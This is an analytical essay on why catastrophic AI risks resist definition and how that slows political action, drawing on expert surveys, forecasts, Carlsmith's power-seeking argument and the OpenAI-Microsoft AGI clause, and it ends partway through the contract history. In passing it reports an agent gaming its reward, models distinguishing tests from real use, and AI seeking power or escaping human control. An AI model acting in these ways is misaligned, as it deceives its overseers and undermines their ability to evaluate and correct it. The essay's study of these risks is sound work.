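# Why AI catastrophe risks are hard to define, and how that affects political action

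## What it takes to define a catastrophe, and why AI resists it

Catastrophic AI risks are ways artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on the scale of a world war or worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and classes a risk as existential if it threatens humanity's long-term potential. Scientists, company heads and governments have warned of such harms, but they disagree about what would happen, when, and how likely it is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worried in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) that confusion over how to sort severe AI hazards could hinder policymakers who want to address them.

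The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published on 30 May 2023. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

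The sentence contains no date, probability, remedy or account of how AI would cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept it short on purpose. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), he wanted the 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the steps to prevent them, and he thought a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Roose also remarked that researchers who expect AI to disrupt whole societies sometimes don't explain how.

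### The four parts of a specification

Fully specifying a risk means stating its pathway (the chain of events that leads to the harm), the amount of harm, its timing, and its probability. The signatories of the May 2023 statement stated only the amount of harm.

Astronomers can sometimes state all of them. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and a month later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers, sent a formal warning to the United Nations. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) described the pathway as an impact somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. The asteroid probably measured 40 to 90 metres, and at the upper end it could cause blast damage as far as 50 km away. The probability of impact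 was 1.3%, and any impact would occur on 22 December 2032.

Governments and astronomers had also agreed in advance how to respond to such probabilities. A probability above 1%, for an object wider than about 10 metres, triggers the warning. The European Space Agency (ESA) explained at the time that if the figure stayed above 1%, a planning group would make recommendations to the United Nations and might start to compare options for a spacecraft mission. Planning on the ground begins at 10%, according to IAWN (2025). None of that proved necessary, because the probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and further observations had brought it down to 0.004% five days later (IAWN, *Final Notification*, 2025).

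In January nobody knew whether the asteroid would hit, but the uncertainty concerned a single number, and astronomers knew which observations would reduce it. With AI the uncertainty is wider. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, but three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said it does not. This condition is usually called ambiguity, meaning that several descriptions or dates of a danger remain possible and there are no agreed probabilities for them.

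An asteroid is easier to define than most dangers. The signatories compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and nobody can predict when the next pandemic will come either. But doctors know how a virus spreads, past outbreaks give an idea of the damage, and a health ministry can stockpile masks without knowing when they will be needed. People can therefore prepare for a danger before all four parts are known. AI is a harder case because its pathway, timing and probability are all in dispute.

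### Two dangers: unsafe development and monopolisation

Unsafe AI development means building powerful AI without adequate protection against accidents, misuse or loss of control. Researchers have specified some of these dangers much better than others. For misuse, Chin describes a short chain of events: a model has capabilities useful for biological or chemical weapons, a malicious actor uses it to make and release one, and many people die. For accidents, CNAS gives the examples of AI trading that crashes a financial market and an AI-assisted command system that sets off an unintended military exchange. Governments already plan for similar events.

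Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, is only loosely specified. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, found "weak plausibility". It treats the remaining uncertainty as a reason for sustained study, whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

The other danger is that one company, state or small group gains lasting control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the power it confers, which is called AGI monopolisation. AGI is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though people disagree on the exact definition. This danger is even harder to specify. The system could cause harm while doing exactly what its owners want, and the amount of harm depends on what they choose to do with it. The timing depends on when AGI arrives, which depends on what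 counts as AGI.

The two dangers are also connected. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in a transformative AGI creates competitive pressure to build it first. A developer in a hurry has reason to skimp on safety, and the winner may end up with a monopoly. A remedy for one danger can also worsen the other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported government licences for makers of the largest models. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspected executives who call for such rules of wanting a cartel of government-approved vendors. He may be unfair about their motives, but having fewer licensed developers might reduce accidents and would also concentrate control of AGI.

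### One blow or many

Even people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe imagine it unfolding in different ways. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or cripples it beyond recovery. The standard example is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, that is told to make paper clips and takes over the world's resources to do so. The severity of such a catastrophe stays low over time and then rises sharply.

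In the accumulative version, the risk builds slowly. Lesser disruptions weaken institutions over many years, until a shock they could otherwise have survived makes them collapse. Kasirzadeh sketches a world in 2035 in which faked video has made elections hard to trust, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone and automated trading shakes weak economies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Each of the earlier harms looks like an ordinary social problem. There is also disagreement about what the term "existential catastrophe" covers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, would not apply it to such a sum of bad events, because he reserves it for a single decisive event.

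A government watching for a decisive catastrophe would monitor a handful of developers and test their newest models for dangerous abilities. It could conclude little from a year without incidents, because harm is expected to stay flat until late. A government watching for an accumulative catastrophe would see plenty of incidents, but the election authority sees the faked videos, the financial regulator sees the trading, and no office adds them up. Nobody yet knows which signals would show that a threshold is near, a question Kasirzadeh leaves open.

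This matters for politics because the public and officials often turn to a problem after a sudden, visible incident, known as a focusing event. If the danger is decisive, the first such event could be the catastrophe itself, unless smaller failures precede it. If the danger is accumulative, focusing events may be frequent, but each may lead only to a law on a single issue, such as faked videos or trading, and leave the combined danger unaddressed.

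### Why the gaps are hard to fill

An AI catastrophe would have no precedent, and Kasirzadeh notes that data for numerical estimates are scarce for such a risk. People therefore rely on judgement, which depends on more than expertise. Fisher and Severini trace the disputes over AGI largely to beliefs about history and technological change that computer science cannot settle. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has described himself as "mildly depressed".

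AI systems also change while people are still describing them. In June 2024 CNAS judged that existing AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any one domain, at least not obviously. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, that several companies put extra safeguards on new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that within a year AI agents went from reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour. They consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible in the years to 2030, so a rule that takes three years to write has to work in all three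 cases.

AI catastrophe is also hard to define because the risk depends on how people respond to it, whereas an asteroid keeps to its orbit whatever anyone says. The harm an AI system can do depends on whether its owner connects it to a power grid or keeps it in a browser window, and on whether rivals treat a warning as a reason to slow down or to hurry. A forecast of AI catastrophe is therefore partly a forecast of what people will do, including the people who read it. If they heed the warning and prevent the catastrophe, the forecast will look exaggerated afterwards.

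There is no settled definition of loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one that officials could use and found none. Some definitions require a superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some cover situations with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for AI models allows for recovery. In car safety, the phrase can mean a skid. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control, ranging from events that are easy to contain to human extinction, but conceded that the boundaries between them are inexact. The choice of definition affects where money and staff go. South Korea's AI safety institute counts loss of control as part of its job, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, whereas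 its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Finally, developers hold much of the evidence. Anyone with a large enough telescope could follow the asteroid 2024 YR4, and three centres calculated its odds of hitting Earth. AI developers, by contrast, often keep key information about their models proprietary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. Some of what the public knows about AI in real cyberattacks comes from the AI companies' own security analyses. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even developers could miss a dangerous ability when they test their own models.

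### How vagueness might slow political action

Political mobilisation is the process by which concern becomes organised demand, then a place on the agenda, then a coalition and finally binding rules. A movement can stall at any of these stages. In 2023 concern about AI was already widespread. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. But concern differs from salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with. AI reached the political agenda quickly. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings in a call for global governance of AI. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. Binding rules came more slowly. Bengio and colleagues found that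 early in 2026 most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write it into law.

Vagueness could explain the lag in at least four ways:

- People discount a distant harm. Someone who hears of extinction at an unknown date may believe it and still vote on rent. If this is the obstacle, a nearer date or a more concrete pathway should raise salience.
- States fail to coordinate on an unknown threshold. Threshold uncertainty means not knowing at what point a dangerous change sets in, even if its consequences are known. Where everyone can see the line, each government knows that its own restraint counts. Where nobody can, each may hope that the line lies further off, a pattern that economists have looked for in laboratory games about the climate.
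- Drafters cannot write an enforceable rule. A company under a duty to prevent loss of control has to know whether a program that ignores one instruction already breaches it. Here the trouble should show up late, when lawyers replace slogans with definitions.
- Opponents can dismiss the danger as speculation. Stix and colleagues fear a sequence in which people cry wolf over minor events and the public then writes off the real danger as remote. On this account better evidence should take the argument away from opponents.

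The lag has other possible explanations, including one that has little to do with definitions. Companies and states that expect to profit from AI, or fear that a rival will, have reason to resist limits however well anyone describes the danger. If interests and rivalry block limits, rules on precisely defined dangers should also stall when they would hurt somebody powerful, and vague dangers should get rules when those rules demand little of anyone. Some critics have instead seen interests as a motive for raising the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that the warning was a marketing ploy.

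Perhaps the descriptions are vague because the case is weak. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because the scenario rests on dubious assumptions about how intelligence and society develop and because any such system would run into physical limits. If so, slow political action would be sound judgement. This view can also be tested, since closer study should then lower estimates of the danger, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Continued vagueness is weak evidence either way, because both sceptics and people who think developers hold the evidence would expect it.

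The remaining possibility is that vagueness helps, because it lets people with different fears sign the same statement. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, signed the extinction statement. He told Fortune (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023) that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. Two months before the statement, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed a letter demanding a six-month pause in the development of the largest models, but few people at the leading laboratories had joined them. The heads of three of those laboratories signed the vaguer extinction statement. If vagueness builds coalitions, they should begin to split once somebody proposes exact wording. But the pause would have held up the laboratories' work for six months, while the extinction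 statement committed them to nothing, so the contrast between the two letters supports the explanation from interests about as well.

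## Expert forecasts: when it might happen, how, and how likely

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when machines would outperform human workers, and the answers depended heavily on how it asked. One group gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, while another gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116.

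*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point at which they can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

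### Two questions about nearly the same event

AI Impacts put the two questions to separate groups, so the gap doesn't come from individuals contradicting themselves. The 2023 survey collected 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the people asked about tasks first read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the main question, the people asked about occupations estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having a hard case in mind may well have led them to give later dates. People may also not think of jobs as bundles of tasks.

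The same survey includes a cleaner test of wording. Half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by given years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities. Everyone saw the same definition, but the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

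Taken literally, the two headline dates imply that people will own machines that do everything better, including AI research, and leave them unused for generations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger TheZvi asked whether respondents really expected this. Probably few did. They answered the question they were shown, and nobody asked them to reconcile their answer with the other question.

### Dates that moved in both directions

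AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the 1,580 respondents whose answers counted gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, narrowing the gap between the two forecasts to 56 years.

Whether experts' timelines have shortened depends on the question and the starting year. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and now 2042. The date for full automation first moved 28 years later, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then earlier to 2116 in 2023 and now 2098. Grace and colleagues also report that, of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, later respondents expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents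 had.

The respondents also may not be representative of the field. About one in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 round replied, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. This could affect the forecasts, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but their careers also depend on those systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a possible bias in the opposite direction, because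 surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Other forecasts define arrival differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets the threshold at AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. His biggest worry about his estimate is how fast AI could speed up AI research. He thinks the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done some of the best modelling of this, but says even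 its members have low confidence in the result.

Under a looser definition, the event may already have happened. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Cybernews asked them about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said such a system already exists, and about 4% said it can't be built.

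| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Portfolio, on the survey of December 2024 | Tasks, then occupations, as above | 50% by 2042, then 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
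| Astral Codex Ten | Could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Playtech, on a poll of October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 22% say it exists |

Definitions account for some of this spread, but I would be wrong to suggest they account for all of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a later year for their target than AI Impacts' respondents give for high-level machine intelligence, even though the Institute's target leaves out physical work and so looks easier to reach. The two groups differ on how soon the technology will arrive as well as on how to define it.

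### What a missed date costs

A forecast with a date is much easier to challenge than an undated warning, because critics can check it against what has happened. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has superhuman AI arriving within about two years. El Louadi (2025) criticized this scenario in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that the sustained self-improvement such scenarios require had not appeared by November 2025, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first described it.

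A year that passes without the predicted event is weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems, though. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance of happening by 2027 also gives a 75% chance that it won't, but headlines seldom mention this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead of a median: a 20% chance by 2048 that machines could do all tasks or occupations, and an 80% chance by 2103. This represents the forecast more honestly but is harder to remember.

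Some warnings are hard to check even when they give a date. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. If governments do regulate and humanity survives, nobody will learn whether he was right.

Forecasters can also predict too late a date, as American officials did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. This may embarrass the forecaster less than predicting too early a date, but it leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Experiments can test whether a date influences the public. Officials can use it mainly to judge how long they have to act.

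### A rule that takes four years

Suppose a law on powerful AI takes four years from first draft to enforcement, and drafting starts at the end of 2026. The law will come too late if the AI arrives before the end of 2030, so the drafters need to know how likely that is.

Alexander's forecast is a short one, with 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. If the chance grows evenly between those years, it reaches about 36% by the end of 2030. For a long forecast, take the 20% by 2048 from AI Impacts. Spread evenly from 2023, that makes about 6% by the end of 2030. The law would be late in roughly one case in three on the short forecast and one in eighteen on the long one. (The two forecasts define arrival differently, so part of the difference is again a matter of words.)

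If the government will accept a 10% chance of being late, it should start drafting four years before the forecast reaches 10%. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2029, so drafting should have started in 2025. The 2023 survey moved both dates two years earlier, to 2027 and 2023, while the median moved 13 years earlier. For full automation of labour, the forecast reached 10% in 2037, so drafting could start as late as 2033.

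Two forecasters can agree on the median date and still disagree about when to start drafting a law. Suppose both give a median of 2047, but one puts the chance at 10% by 2027 and the other doesn't reach 10% until 2040. If drafting has to start four years before the chance reaches 10%, it should have started in 2023 under the first forecast but can wait until 2036 under the second, a difference that is lost when only the medians are reported.

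Surveys are least reliable for the early years. Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probability curves, so a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 could mean that one respondent in ten was certain of it and the rest ruled it out. Forecasts also go out of date. Some of the probability that people assigned in 2023 fell on years that have since passed without high-level machine intelligence, so a ministry would need new forecasts each year.

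Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't directly predict when it will cause harm. Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Lawmakers might have most of that time to address unemployment, but they might have no extra time to prevent a loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a system before anyone sells it.

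### Which catastrophe, and how likely

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify the form of the danger. A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

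The researchers divided AI risks into 24 categories. For each category within their expertise, the panellists spread probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this first for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. In 18 of the 24 categories, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

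The survey counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. These are very different events. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that panellists may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The survey's 18 categories therefore do not represent 18 separate one-in-ten chances of ruin.

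The figures also can't be added together to show that a catastrophe is almost certain. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps to make a bioweapon fits at least two of them, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur. They treat 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the thresholds could push a category across it.

The survey is more useful for comparing dangers that everyone judged by the same standard. Two of its categories roughly match the dangers of unsafe development and monopolisation. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, scored 16.6%. Power centralisation, which is broader than a monopoly on AGI because it also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, scored 18%. When the panellists imagined that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective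 efforts to reduce the risks, competitive dynamics fell to 7%, but power centralisation only to 11%. One panellist's explanation was that the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical fixes alone can't easily reverse that. If the panel is right, ordinary safety measures would reduce the danger of monopolisation less than that of unsafe development.

The experts disagreed when asked to name their three main worries from all 24 categories. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the risks differently. Portfolio reports that 83% of them saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that spreads false information, such as faked video, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

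Estimates of the risk of extinction vary even more. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question put to the audience of a public event at Harvard, but those people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also gives a figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

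Even if everyone agreed on 10%, they might still disagree about what to do. AI Impacts also asked in 2024 what pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster development was chosen by 34%, the current pace by 29% and slower development by 34%. Support for more safety research was far broader, at 72%. Better-defined probabilities might therefore help win parliamentary approval for a research budget but do little to build support for a slowdown.

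### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because many houses have burned, and astronomers could calculate the odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 because they know how orbits work. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a tested theory. Nobody can check their skill either. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain hundreds of times can be checked against how often it rained, but nobody can build up a similar record of extinction forecasts.

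Other critics go after the reasoning behind the numbers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an influential argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the aims people want will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use.
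4. Some of the agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of the six steps conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Giving every step 90% produces a final estimate of 53%, while 80% produces 26% and 50% produces less than 2%. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps can therefore lead to very different final estimates.

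Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth steps. Defenders of these steps usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that most agents will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that even if power is useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

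He accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he finds no argument that such failures grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity. He also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. That refusal is weak evidence of how a far more capable system with real tools would act. His main point, which doesn't depend on this exchange, is that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion, though it could still be true.

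El Louadi makes the bolder claim that the record so far is evidence against the danger. He points out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose steeply. But no model can score above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. His observation that AI doesn't improve itself is also now contested. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26% of the researchers thought that AI capable of improving itself already existed, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. El Louadi still considers the concentration of power in a few companies an observable danger, and he thinks that talk of extinction distracts from it.

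### What can be done without agreed probabilities

Evidence might resolve some of the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of opposing arguments contradicted each other outright, compared with 37% on jobs. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, less over values, and seldom over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. These are in principle empirical questions, but Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project that brought opposing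 experts together for months produced little agreement. Their own findings also come from podcast guests, who are hardly a random sample.

The people who run the surveys claim less for their numbers than headlines do. The published paper on the 2023 survey says that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth and are only part of the evidence. That caveat is fair, and it concedes a good part of Narayanan and Kapoor's point. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Grace replied in *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods, and the paper reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

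Still, a government that refuses to use a probability has to decide anyway, and if it does nothing, it is treating the risk as small enough to ignore. A rough range is often enough, though unreliable numbers are a much bigger obstacle to expensive measures than to cheap ones. A duty to report serious accidents costs little and may be worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. A ban on the largest models would cost so much that the same difference could decide whether it is justified.

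*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the difficulty begins before anyone estimates a probability, because the event must first be specified and nobody can list all the catastrophes that AI might cause. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers then receive a summary, and the process repeats. The teams are kept separate so that the scenario writers don't assess their own work. Writing out a scenario in detail can also lower its estimated likelihood, because implausible steps become easier to spot.

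The underlying mathematics is a standard insurance model. If N catastrophes occur in a given period, and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of AI disaster happens once in fifty years on average and costs $200 billion. Over five years, the expected number of disasters is 0.1 and the expected loss is $20 billion. An analyst who relied only on history would find no such disaster on record and put the expected loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues want to use scenarios to supply the estimates that the historical record can't.

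Carpenter and colleagues model their procedure on American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. The insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims, but not how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues also want estimates of likelihood, which are harder to make. An underwriter asked for the odds of an AI catastrophe would be guessing much as the surveyed researchers do. But the loss estimates are useful even before anybody agrees on the odds, because a finance ministry can use them to work out who would pay for a disaster and whether they could afford it.

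## AGI monopolisation and the attempt to define AGI in a contract

For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on the arrival of AGI. Microsoft could sell products built on OpenAI's technology but had no rights to AGI itself. Unlike experts who disagree about the meaning of AGI in a survey, the two companies had billions of dollars at stake in the definition, and they changed the terms at least three times.

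### Why OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed a lot of money for computing power. Building a product would have meant changing its focus, so it instead licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the announcement of this investment and OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

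The exclusion followed from OpenAI's mission. Without the exclusion, Microsoft, which answers to shareholders, would have had a commercial claim on the most powerful technology OpenAI hoped to build. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI. But it would not have prevented a monopoly, because a declaration of AGI would have left OpenAI in sole control.

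Under the structure OpenAI described at the time, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology (Fortune, 2024). VentureBeat asked what it meant for half a dozen people to decide this when nobody agreed on the definition. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. The AI Impacts forecasts differed by decades depending only on whether they concerned tasks or jobs.

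Microsoft signed anyway, and its executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to the technology news site The Information. The provision's vagueness probably made the deal easier, since neither side had to work out what it might be giving up.

Microsoft also had some influence over OpenAI's board, which had the power to declare that AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft had the most to lose from such a declaration. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft had no board seat but had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, Microsoft executives discussed candidates for a new board with him while he negotiated his return, and they objected to some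 of them. The documents are a partial selection that supports Musk's case.

### A definition in dollars

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes The Information's report that they would consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That was about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure comes from investor documents that The Information saw.

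The test made commercial sense because Microsoft could expect its full return before it lost access. It also meant that OpenAI was a long way from reaching AGI as the contract defined it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in 2019 that OpenAI's caps on investors' profits were too high to constrain them much, and heise online put OpenAI's expected loss for 2024 at around $5 billion.

But profit is a poor measure of what the charter describes. A popular product could earn $100 billion over enough years without outperforming people at most work. A system that did outperform them might earn very little if its owner kept it for research or lost customers to a cheaper rival. Someone could also use AGI to seize power without selling it first.

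The test was also less exact than it looks. According to heise online, a model had to generate the profits, but under the wording Willison quotes, it only had to be able to generate them. Past profits appear in a company's accounts, but judging the ability to earn them requires a forecast, which the two companies could have argued about for as long as they could have argued about intelligence.

### From a board to a panel to a calendar

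By 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to OODA Loop's summary of another outlet's report. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and his company was pushing to remove the contract's AGI clause.

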